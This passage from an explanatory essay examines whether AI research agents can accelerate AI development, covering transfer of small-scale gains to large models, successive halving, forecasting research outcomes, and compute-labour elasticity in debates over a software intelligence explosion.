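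Model size may not be the main cause of these reversals, because the dataset and parts of the test procedure also changed. Safdar and Saadeldin link two of the three reversals to the larger number of classes. The smallest effects could also be noise. But companies also change their data and procedures between small and large runs, so an agent that never rechecks its findings would be a problem whether or not model size was the main cause.

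Only one of these projects took an idea into a company's production training. In the Anthropic project mentioned earlier, Wen and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. It is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

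recovered share = (new model − weak teacher) ÷ (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

Each term is a model's accuracy. If the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% with correct labels, a recovered share of 0.97 means the new model scores 79.4%. The agents reached 0.97 in five days on a task where the model judges which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters, and the strong model had four billion.

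The researchers tried two of the agents' ideas on new tasks, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The best idea worked for checking both mathematics and code. The other worked for mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much worse on code.

For the production test, Wen and colleagues chose another of the top ideas, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap. This method uses the strong model's own preferences to estimate how likely each of the weak teacher's labels is to be wrong, then corrects the labels. With Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured those preferences badly, because they asked the model for only a one-letter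 choice, without letting it reason first. The idea may still work in large models, but the result shows that a large gain in a small experiment may depend on conditions nobody had noticed.

An idea can also pass a test on new data for the wrong reason. On the mathematics task, the agents found that the most common answer to a problem is often correct, so they could label solutions without learning anything from the weak teacher. Such shortcuts even worked on harder, held-out questions. Good ideas can also fail when tested on small models. Reinforcement learning approaches mostly failed in these experiments, but the researchers think they might work in more capable models.

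### Gains that need no forecast

Agents can find some improvements that take very little compute to test at full size. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in 2025, writes many versions of a program, runs them and builds on the best. It worked on a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a chip, which multiplied matrices during the training of Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster and shortened Gemini's training by 1%, which implies that the kernel took about a twentieth of the training time. On a run that cost as much as Grok 4's, 1% would be worth nearly $5 million.

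Engineers can time a kernel at full size, and a correct one doesn't change what the model learns, apart from rounding effects, so nobody had to predict this gain from a smaller model. Training repeats the operation at every step, so time saved over a few steps will also be saved over millions. But a new optimizer's effect builds up over the whole run, so engineers can learn little about it from the first few steps.

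Even kernel improvements don't always carry over to larger scale. A kernel that is fast for one matrix size or chip may be slow for another, and rounding differences can build up in a long run. If training reaches 40% of the chips' peak speed, as in the earlier cost estimates, even perfect kernels could make it at most 2.5 times as fast without changing the arithmetic. To go further, agents would need to change what the model learns from each operation, and testing such changes requires training runs.

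Improvements to the agents themselves are also fairly easy to test in real use. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let one agent rewrite the code that controls another agent's search and memory. In eight days it proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven. On four sets of tasks that had played no part in the selection, the final agent matched or beat one that people had developed over two years. These results show that the gains transfer to new tasks, but not whether they transfer to larger models. But a company can find out whether a rewritten agent is better by giving it real work for a few days, without first training a frontier model.

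### How much so few cases can show

| Work | Where the agents searched | Later test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanochat | 110 million parameters | 730 million | 11% less training time |
| Xu and colleagues | 20 million | 340 million | 105 of about 150 designs still ahead |
| Xu and colleagues | 20 million | 1.3 billion | Best five ahead by 0.07 to 0.97 points |
| Liu and colleagues | 150 million | 1.3 billion | One design, ahead on every group of tests |
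| Chen and colleagues | 10 minutes of training | 60 minutes | Six programs behind; recombined ideas ahead |
| Safdar and Saadeldin | 5.8 million, 10 classes | 22 million, 100 classes | Three training choices reversed |
| Wen and colleagues | Half a billion and 4 billion | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain within the noise |

In every row, the people who ran the search also ran the later test. Outsiders could repeat some of these tests, since several of the projects have published their code.

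Agents' improvements to language-model pre-training held up in a larger model in three projects, nanochat and the two searches for linear attention. Even if these were a random sample of agents' discoveries, three successes out of three would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, because a 37% rate produces three successes in a row about one time in 20. The sample is not random, since each team scaled up its most promising results and failures often go unpublished. But a company would also pick the best results, so the success rate for an agent's top ideas matters more in practice than the rate for all of them.

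Many projects stop before testing their gains at larger scale. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models propose hundreds of ideas and tested them automatically. This search cut the time to train a model of 124 million parameters from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, although the best human recipe took 2.1 minutes. In a separate task, it raised the mathematics score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 48.0% to 69.4%, partly by removing two standard parts of a reinforcement-learning method. It is unknown whether removing them would help in other set-ups. Yang (2026) acknowledges in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments, that they did not test transfer to larger models or other datasets.

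The pre-training tests were also far smaller than frontier training runs. The largest, by Liu and colleagues, used about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took more than 600,000 times as much. Anthropic's test on Claude Sonnet 4 came much closer to the conditions in which a company would use an idea, but it covered only one post-training idea and provides little evidence about architectures or optimizers.

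Cost explains the lack of tests at frontier scale, but not at a billion parameters. At the chip prices assumed earlier, one run of the size Liu and colleagues used costs about $1,350. Testing 20 randomly chosen agent ideas at that size would cost about $27,000, less than half what METR allowed its six agents to spend on the speedrun.

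## How can a company choose which ideas to test at scale?

A company can afford large tests of only a few ideas, and it has to choose them using evidence from small models. It can get more out of that evidence by testing in rounds or improving the small tests. It could also skip some tests if people or AI models can recognise a good idea by reading it.

### Successive halving

Suppose a company has 64 ideas. The smallest useful test of an idea costs 1 unit of compute and a full test costs 64, so testing every idea in full would cost 4,096 units. Successive halving saves most of this by dropping weak ideas early:

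1. Test all 64 ideas at cost 1 and keep the best 16.
2. Test those 16 at cost 4 and keep the best 4.
3. Test those 4 at cost 16 and keep the best one.
4. Test that one at cost 64.

Each round costs 64 units, so the total is 256, a sixteenth of the cost of testing every idea in full. At $210 for the smallest test, the company would pay about $54,000 instead of $860,000. The rounds must run in sequence, so if every test gets the same number of chips, the procedure takes about a third longer than running all the full tests at once.

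The name comes from the original version, which drops only the worst half each round and would use 448 units here. Karnin and colleagues proposed it in 2013, and *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) adapted it to choosing training settings. In that use, each later round trains for longer, so the company can continue the surviving runs and needs compute only for the extra steps. Testing an idea on a larger model requires a new run from the start.

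*Timestep Weighting* (2026) used successive halving to choose a setting for reinforcement learning on image and robot tasks. The procedure used about half the compute needed to try every candidate, and the chosen setting matched or beat a standard reference in most tasks. For one robot task, though, the procedure missed the best candidate.

### Ideas that help only at large scale

Successive halving works badly for an idea that does poorly in small models but well in large ones. Suppose the smallest test uses 10²⁰ FLOP, and one of the 64 ideas is the hypothetical architecture from earlier, which starts out 10% less efficient than the baseline but improves faster with scale.

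| Cost of the test | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | A run like Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.67 |

An idea that does nothing has a multiplier of 1.00, so this idea scores lower than even useless ones in the first round, and the company drops it.

*LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves for machine-learning methods, shows the same weakness in real data. Successive halving almost always picked the best or second-best method among those whose curves rarely cross, but it did so less often, and made worse picks, among those whose curves often cross.

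One remedy is to reserve four places in the 16-unit tests for ideas chosen regardless of their small-scale results, then test the best of the four at 64 units. This adds 128 units, for a total of 384, which is still less than a tenth of what testing everything would take. The architecture would just match the baseline at 16 units and lead it by 6% at 64. Another idea might lead by more at 16 units, so the company should also look at how each idea's multiplier changes between the small-scale test and the 16-unit test.

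If the company fills the four places at random, the architecture has only a one in 16 chance of getting one. The company would do better to choose ideas that it has some reason to expect will improve with scale. The small tests could provide that reason if the multiplier rises between cost 1 and cost 4, but noise makes such a rise hard to detect. On the hypothetical baseline curve used earlier, the architecture's loss is 0.0053 worse than the baseline's at cost 1 and 0.0023 worse at cost 4. With the speedrun's seed noise and a single run of each recipe at each size, the standard error of that change is 0.0026, almost as large as the change. Eight runs at each size would reveal the trend, but they would take 40 units per idea, nearly two-thirds of a full test. The company will therefore usually have to rely on a theoretical argument that an idea will improve with scale.

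*Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) turned this kind of hedge into a general method. It runs successive halving several times with different starting points. If a full test uses 81 units of compute, one group starts with 81 candidates at 1 unit each, another with 27 at 3 units, a third with 9 at 9 units, and a fourth with 6 at 27 units. The last group has 5 candidates, which all get the full test. Running all five groups uses up to about five times as much compute as running only one.

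In the paper's main experiments, which tuned small image-recognition networks, the hedge was unnecessary. Repeating only the group that dropped candidates fastest gave the best results on two of the three image datasets and nearly the best on the third. But those experiments compared settings for one kind of network, and bad settings can often be identified early. The results therefore provide little evidence about architectures whose benefits appear only in large models.

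A company could also forecast each candidate's learning curve and keep the candidates with the best forecasts. *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes* (Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that predict which links people will click. The forecasts worked reasonably well, but they required data from some complete runs, and using that compute for ordinary successive halving worked better. A company with records of many old runs might not need these extra runs.

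### More ideas or better tests?

With more compute for small experiments, a company can either test more ideas or test each idea better. A simple model shows how these compare. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the ideas' true gains at large scale, and *r* the correlation between small-scale scores and those gains. If both are normally distributed, an idea that scores *z* standard deviations above average in the small test has an expected large-scale gain of *r* × *s* × *z* above the average idea. The company picks the top scorer, so *z* is the largest of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution:

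expected gain of the chosen idea = *r* × *s* × (expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws)

The expected maximum is 2.51 for 100 ideas and 3.24 for 1,000. The table assumes that the average idea has no effect and that *s* is 5 percentage points of compute multiplier.

| Ideas tested | Expected maximum | Gain if *r* = 0.50 | Gain if *r* = 0.65 | Gain if *r* = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.8% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
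| 100 | 2.51 | 6.3% | 8.1% | 10.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 8.1% | 10.5% | 13.0% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 9.6% | 12.5% | 15.4% |

Testing 1,000 ideas instead of 100 helps about as much as raising *r* from 0.50 to 0.65. A thousand tests at $210 each cost the same as a hundred at $2,100 each. This suggests that the company should run fewer, larger tests if using ten times the compute per test raises *r* above 0.65. It would also save about $20,000 by not coding the other 900 ideas.

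Repeating a test also raises *r*, but only up to a point. Suppose the true small-scale gains have a correlation of 0.8 with the large-scale ones. With noise like that in the winner's-curse example, one run per idea gives an *r* of 0.29, and eight runs give 0.59. More repeats can't raise it above 0.8, because they don't remove the error that comes from testing small models instead of large ones.

*When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) examines why drug discovery became more expensive even as laboratory tools improved enormously. Automated screening had cut the cost of testing a library of compounds tenfold since the mid-1990s, yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010. The paper suggests that laboratory tests became worse, on average, at predicting what works in patients, and that even a small decline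 in predictive accuracy could cancel out large gains in speed.

In Scannell and Bosley's model, each candidate drug has a screening score and a true quality, which are correlated to some degree. Developers take forward every candidate that scores above a threshold, and the model calculates the share of these that would succeed. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 increased this share more than screening ten times as many candidates did. When the correlation was very low, extra screening hardly helped.

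The formula above favors quantity more, partly because it measures the average gain of one winner instead of the share of successes. Raising *r* from 0.50 to 0.60 increases that gain by 20%, while going from 100 ideas to 1,000 increases it by 29%. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 19%, so the better test helps more than another tenfold increase in ideas once a company already has a great many, as companies with research agents probably do.

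Scannell and Bosley also found that several mediocre tests in a row do not replace one good test. In one comparison, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 found one good drug for every 14 candidates screened. Three successive tests with correlations of 0.6 needed 70 candidates per good drug, and a smaller share of the drugs that passed were good. A second test can make decisions worse if it mostly repeats the first and has little relation to the final outcome. The lower rungs of a scaling ladder may have this problem, because results from two small models of similar size will tend to match without adding much evidence about a model thousands of times larger.

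To use the formula, a company needs to know its own *r*. Scannell and Bosley note that drug companies never directly measure most of these correlations. An AI company could measure one at moderate scale by training larger models with a random sample of ideas, including some that did badly in small tests. The sample would have to be fairly large, because with 20 ideas and a true correlation of 0.50, the standard error is about 0.17, too large to distinguish 0.50 from 0.65. With 100 ideas, the standard error is about 0.08.

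### Do ratings predict results?

Reading a proposal takes almost no time compared with testing it, so even a weak ability to recognise good ideas would be valuable. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) studied how well experts can judge ideas before they are tested. They recruited 43 researchers, who each carried out one randomly assigned idea and spent an average of 103 hours on it. A system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas and human experts had written 19, all about new ways to prompt language models. Experts had rated the ideas beforehand, and expert reviewers rated the finished projects without knowing who had written the ideas.

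| Average score out of 10 | Before the work | After the work |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Reviewers scored the AI ideas above the human ideas before the experiments were run and below them afterwards, though the final gap could be due to chance. Beforehand, reviewers often assumed that a method would be effective. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed missing baselines, unsuitable measurements and heavy computing requirements. The researchers who ran the experiments had changed some details, but Si and colleagues found that these changes explain only a small part of the drop in scores.

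The best-rated ideas mostly did not come out best. If they had, a drop in the average would not matter for choosing ideas. The correlation (*r*) between expected and actual effectiveness was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones. With an *r* of 0.17, picking the top-rated of 100 ideas gains less than using a small test with an *r* of 0.50 to pick the best of ten. But the experts may have been better judges than these correlations indicate, because with so few projects the standard error of each is about 0.2, and disagreement among reviewers would also hide some of the relationship.

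### Can language models predict the results?

Language models may have an advantage over human experts because they can learn from thousands of past results. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers and let it look up earlier research. Given descriptions of two ideas without their results, the system predicted which did better on a set of benchmarks. It was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs, each of which included an idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

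Without this training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time were right in only about half of cases. An answer counted as correct only if the model also gave it with the two ideas in reverse order. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored 25%, so these models may have been slightly better at the task than a score near 50% suggests.

On 45 pairs about language processing, the system scored 64.4%, while groups of five experts, deciding by majority vote, scored 48.9%. The difference is seven pairs, which is decent evidence that the system is no worse than the experts, but weak evidence that it is much better. The most relevant test used 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, about half of them written by an AI system. The trained system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

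Published papers may also make the task look easier than it is. A paper usually reports that its new method beat older ones, so a system could do well by picking the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found that the system's accuracy did not depend on which idea was newer. They also checked 289 other possible shortcuts, and accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 69% where it gave the wrong one. The shortcuts therefore explain some, but not most, of the system's success.

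*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. After training on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, an eight-billion-parameter model chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. Neither project used its system to choose experiments in a working research programme.

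### Judgement with a short experiment

In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) used a language model to choose which ideas to test. At each step, a research agent proposed 15 versions of its program. The language model compared them in a knockout tournament, and the agent fully trained and tested only the winner. The agent had 24 hours on one chip for each of 20 machine-learning tasks. Scores ran from 0, for the worst agent's result, to 1, for the best published result.

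With random choices, the agent averaged 0.684. When the model chose by reading the plans, the code and the earlier results, the average rose to 0.711. When it could also run five-minute pilot experiments, the average was 0.729. Running all 15 versions each time and picking the best would have given 0.748, if the extra runs had taken no time. Reading alone achieved about 40% of the possible improvement, and reading plus pilots about 70%. With either method, the agent reached the unguided agent's final score in roughly 15 hours. But the improvement was only just statistically significant, and Foster and colleagues tested the methods on only one agent system.

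In a separate test on 1,000 pairs of programs from earlier searches, three leading models picked the better program 65% to 67% of the time by reading them. Five-minute pilots raised accuracy to 78.5%, and four-hour pilots raised it only to 84.0%. Reliability also depended on how the pilots saved time. Pilots that used all the training data were more reliable than those that used a sample, and removing the learning-rate schedule made the predictions much worse.

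These percentages can be converted into the correlation *r* from the formula above. If scores and gains are normally distributed, a method that correctly orders a share *p* of random pairs has *r* = sin(180° × (*p* − ½)).

| Method of choosing | Pairs ordered correctly | Equivalent *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five experts | 48.9% | About 0 |
| Wen and colleagues, unpublished ideas | 63.6% | 0.41 |
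| Foster and colleagues, reading only | 65–67% | 0.44–0.52 |
| Foster and colleagues, five-minute pilots | 78.5% | 0.78 |
| Foster and colleagues, four-hour pilots | 84.0% | 0.88 |
| Magnusson and colleagues, small models choosing datasets | About 80% | 0.81 |

The rows come from different kinds of choices, so their exact order means little. Foster and colleagues also left out pairs with nearly equal results, which makes their figures look better. They used pilots to predict the results of runs that took at most a day on one chip, not the results of training a frontier model.

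Still, an *r* of 0.41 would be useful. By the formula, picking the best of 1,000 ideas by reading alone would gain slightly more than testing 100 of them and picking the best, if the tests had an *r* of 0.50. This is probably too optimistic, because the best-looking of 1,000 proposals may be the one that benefits most from the judge's mistakes. Agents that judge their own ideas have done less well. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), agents proposed and ranked 415 small experiments, and another system tried to run them all. The agents' top-ranked experiments were the most valuable ones more often than random picks were, but the study could not show that they were better than the experiments each agent had written first.

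### Choosing the next step at Anthropic

Most research decisions, such as what to check after a confusing result, are smaller than choosing an idea. Anthropic tested models on these smaller decisions using its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Suggestions from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time, compared with 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

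Anthropic chose these moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, so the 64% does not mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both results are accurate, the judge would prefer a model's suggestion in most cases only if more than two-thirds of all moments were of the first kind.

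The judge could also have favoured suggestions that resembled its own. The 20% result shows that it did not always prefer the models' suggestions, but it doesn't rule out a smaller bias. The judge also knew where the researcher's choice had led, but had to guess how the model's suggestion would have turned out because nobody had tried it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* points out that no outsider has audited the data. The 13-point rise between the two models is more informative than either score because both were tested on the same moments, although with 129 moments the rise is only about twice its standard error.

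### Using judgement and tests together

A company can combine a model's judgement with small tests. Suppose a small test has an *r* of 0.50 and the model's judgement has an *r* of 0.40. If their errors are unrelated, the best combination of the two has an *r* of about 0.59. For a company with 100 ideas, adding the model's judgement is worth as much as testing about 350 ideas instead, and it costs almost nothing.

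The benefit of combining the judge with the test mostly disappears if both make the same mistakes. If the correlation between their scores is 0.6, the combination has an *r* of only 0.52. This is a real risk because the public record from which models learn consists mostly of experiments on small models. A judge trained on that record may learn to predict small-scale results, which the company can already measure cheaply. It would then have no particular skill at choosing ideas for the places reserved for those that help only at large scale.

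AI companies have better training data in their own records of which gains held at each size. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) is a public attempt at something similar. It trained agents on experiments that used little compute and tested them on choosing settings for experiments that used more. The agents came closer to the best settings than the other methods compared. Choosing settings is easier than judging new ideas, though, because the options are known in advance.

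## Does the cost of testing limit how far AI can speed up its own development?

A company that chooses its experiments well learns more from them, but it still needs compute to run them. AI research therefore has two main inputs. One is labour, the work of people and agents. The other is experiment compute, the compute used for research experiments rather than for final training runs and serving customers. Agents add only labour. If a company gained the millions of automated researchers that GovAI expects, it would have no more chips for experiments than before. Unless labour can replace experiments, most of those researchers would spend their time waiting for results.

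### What ten times the labour would achieve

Economists use a production function, a formula that relates output to inputs, to work out how much one input can achieve when another is scarce. The usual choice in this debate is:

research effort = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

K is experiment compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per unit of labour. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce input limits output however much of the other is available. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

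Suppose agents increase labour tenfold while experiment compute stays the same, and progress is proportional to research effort. If effort is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 (a case where σ is 1), progress speeds up by 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times. Each further tenfold increase in labour multiplies the speed by 3.5 again, without limit.

If the two inputs have equal weights and σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the speed-up is 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8 times. Infinite labour would remove only the second term in the brackets, so progress could never more than double. The arithmetic is the same as in the Amdahl's law example, where half the research cycle was thinking and half was waiting for training runs.

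The table uses equal weights and shows how much faster progress becomes at other elasticities.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1.00 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | None |

With ten times the labour, the speed-up is between 1.8 and 4.6, depending on which elasticity is right. With a thousand times the labour, it could be 2 or 330. The elasticity therefore matters most after agents have taken over most of the research. The weights matter too. If σ is 0.5, lowering the weight on compute to 0.2 raises the ceiling on the speed-up from 2 to 5.

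### What companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated from the strength of this response that σ is 2.58, which would make compute and labour good substitutes.

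They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. It replaces compute with the number of such experiments a company can afford:

experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

Here x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size of a frontier run, x is 1,000. In this version the estimate of σ was −0.10. In theory σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows in proportion.

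The two versions give different results because one uses the price of a unit of compute and the other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment. Compute has become cheaper, but frontier-sized experiments have become much more expensive because frontier models have grown faster than the price of compute has fallen. If researchers could easily replace these experiments, companies should have responded to the rising price by relying much more on staff and less on compute. Whitfill and Wu find little sign of this, so their formula treats staff and compute as complements.

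The data are too weak to settle the question. The companies did not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant. The near-zero estimate therefore reflects how headcount moved with prices and training compute, and provides no separate evidence of how many experiments the companies chose to run. Epoch AI's later breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests that research compute was closer to nine times training compute than a third of it. The estimate would not change if the true ratio was different but constant, but it could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over the years, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge.

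They also note that if the simple version were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the result. But they had calculated research compute from training compute, so adding it was bound to have a large effect. The simple version also has a problem, because calculating compute prices another way lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which changes the result from substitutes to complements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose nine authors include both Whitfill and Wu, calls their findings inconclusive.

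### Can factories tell us about AI research?

Before this study, the best evidence came from other industries. Epoch AI's researchers cited an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of about 0.7 in American manufacturing. They argued that a value this low would stop any acceleration driven by software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold, but acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research.

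*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, responds to the argument that limited compute would prevent such an explosion. In a software intelligence explosion, AI keeps improving AI at an accelerating pace without any additional hardware. Davidson agrees that limited compute is the best objection to the idea, but expects it to matter mainly in the late stages.

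One of Davidson's replies is that factories are a poor guide to AI research. In studies of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, the ratio of the two typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas agents could change it by a factor of thousands. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because companies eventually reorganise their work around whatever has become plentiful. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best at the company.

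These are good reasons not to rely on 0.7, but they don't show what the right number is. Davidson settles on a range of about 0.83 to 1, largely because lower values imply ceilings that seem implausible. At 0.71, for instance, even trillions of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about six times as fast. That judgement rests on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. A sceptic could accept the low ceiling on the grounds that if an idea needs a test near frontier scale, a brilliant researcher has to wait as long for the result as an average one.

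His range also leaves more uncertainty than he suggests. He writes that the choice of value within it makes little difference as long as labour is no more than a thousand times its human level. But at a thousand times, the formula implies that progress would be 10 times as fast at one end of the range and 32 times as fast at the other.

### Can many small experiments replace large ones?

Davidson's most important reply is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such, and agents may find ways to run more experiments on the same chips. In the case with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the labour made progress 1.8 times as fast. If the agents also learned to get the same information from experiments a quarter of the size, the company could run four times as many. The speed-up would then be 1 ÷ (0.5/4 + 0.5/10), or 5.7 times, which more labour alone could never achieve.

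Researchers inside AI companies disagree about how far AI can speed up its own development. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading companies to imagine having 30 AI copies of every colleague, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while compute grew at its usual rate. This would multiply the available labour by 900. Most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run, and one said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute.

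| Researcher | Speed-up of AI progress over the following years | Speed-up of experimental work from using smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 times | More than from removing all bugs (1.5 to 2 times) |
| 3 | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 15% to 20% |

Two of the five expected almost nothing from smaller experiments, and the other three expected a great deal. The interviews explain some of the disagreement. Researchers already run small experiments routinely, and the time needed to code them usually limits how many they run, so agents should allow many more. But one researcher said this has limited value if the results don't hold at larger scale, and gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1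 or GPT-2.

With equal weights, a speed-up of 2 to 20 times from 900 times the labour implies an elasticity of substitution between about 0.5 and 0.93, which would make the inputs complements. But an elasticity of 1 with a weight of one-third on labour would give a speed-up of nearly 10 times, also within the researchers' range, so their answers can't settle the question either. The interviewers found the five researchers through their own professional networks and spoke to them in March 2024, when agents could do very little research.

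The required experiments may also grow with the frontier. Suppose frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year while a company's research compute grows 3.3-fold, the recent growth rate of the world's total AI computing capacity. The number of frontier-sized experiments the company can run then falls by about a third each year. To compensate, its researchers must make their experiments 1.5 times smaller relative to the frontier each year and still learn as much from them. To speed up progress as well, agents must shrink the experiments faster than that.

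Davidson answers that algorithms did not improve more slowly over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell sharply. This is good evidence that progress does not require a fixed number of frontier-sized tests. It doesn't show that labour made up the difference, because total compute was growing very quickly and researchers could run more experiments of every smaller size. A software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth in compute.

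The results in earlier sections fall between these positions. Researchers can forecast a single model's loss from much smaller runs, but in one study Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as model size increased tenfold. An agent that could predict when an advantage would shrink with scale would save its company many large runs. Nobody has yet shown that agents can do this better than people.

### Better choices and cheaper training

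Agents could also get more from their experiments by choosing better ones and stopping hopeless ones early. In the tests by Foster and colleagues, letting a language model choose which programs to train had about the same effect as using 1.6 times as much compute. In the example with ten times the labour, the same gain would raise the speed-up from 1.8 to 2.8.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasters behind the scenario AI 2027, is built around this possibility. In its simulations, agents first automate coding, which lets a company run experiments faster. Further coding improvements then matter less and less because compute for experiments runs short, and progress comes to depend mainly on research taste. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it has much the same effect as more compute.

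The forecasters describe a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of AI capabilities takes less time than the last even though neither coding nor compute improves. This happens if taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Some simulations go from fully automated research to superintelligence within months. In others, the acceleration fades until the company gets more compute. One of the forecasters, Eli, gave a 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding, and a 60% chance within three years. His model alone gave 26% and 43%. He raised the figures partly because companies with abundant labour could move to research that needs less compute. The forecasters say many of the model's numbers are guesses, and the speed at which taste improves is one of the hardest to measure.

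Taste also has limits. By the formula in the previous section, a perfect judge would pick an idea only twice as good as one chosen from the same set using small tests with a correlation of 0.50. The judge would also save the compute used for those tests, but any further gain would have to come from better ideas or more informative experiments.

Davidson also replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so the number of experiments is not fixed.

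GovAI, like Whitfill and Wu, counters that more efficient training improves the frontier run as much as the experiments. If a company uses the gain to train a more capable model with the same compute, and its experiments have to keep up with that model, it can run no more of them than before. The company could instead stay at the same capability for a while. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a common estimate for pre-training, it could then run three times as many experiments at that level, giving up more capable models in the short term for faster research. Problems that appear only on very large numbers of chips would still need large tests.

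Agents can do some research without large experiments, such as improving the software around a model, fine-tuning it for special purposes or producing better training data. One researcher Forethought interviewed said that fine-tuning takes little compute and that a shortage of talent limits it more. Davidson argues that only one such route has to work, since AI companies will choose whichever makes the best use of abundant labour. This reply deals best with the objection that experiments get larger as frontier models do, because these routes avoid frontier-scale experiments.

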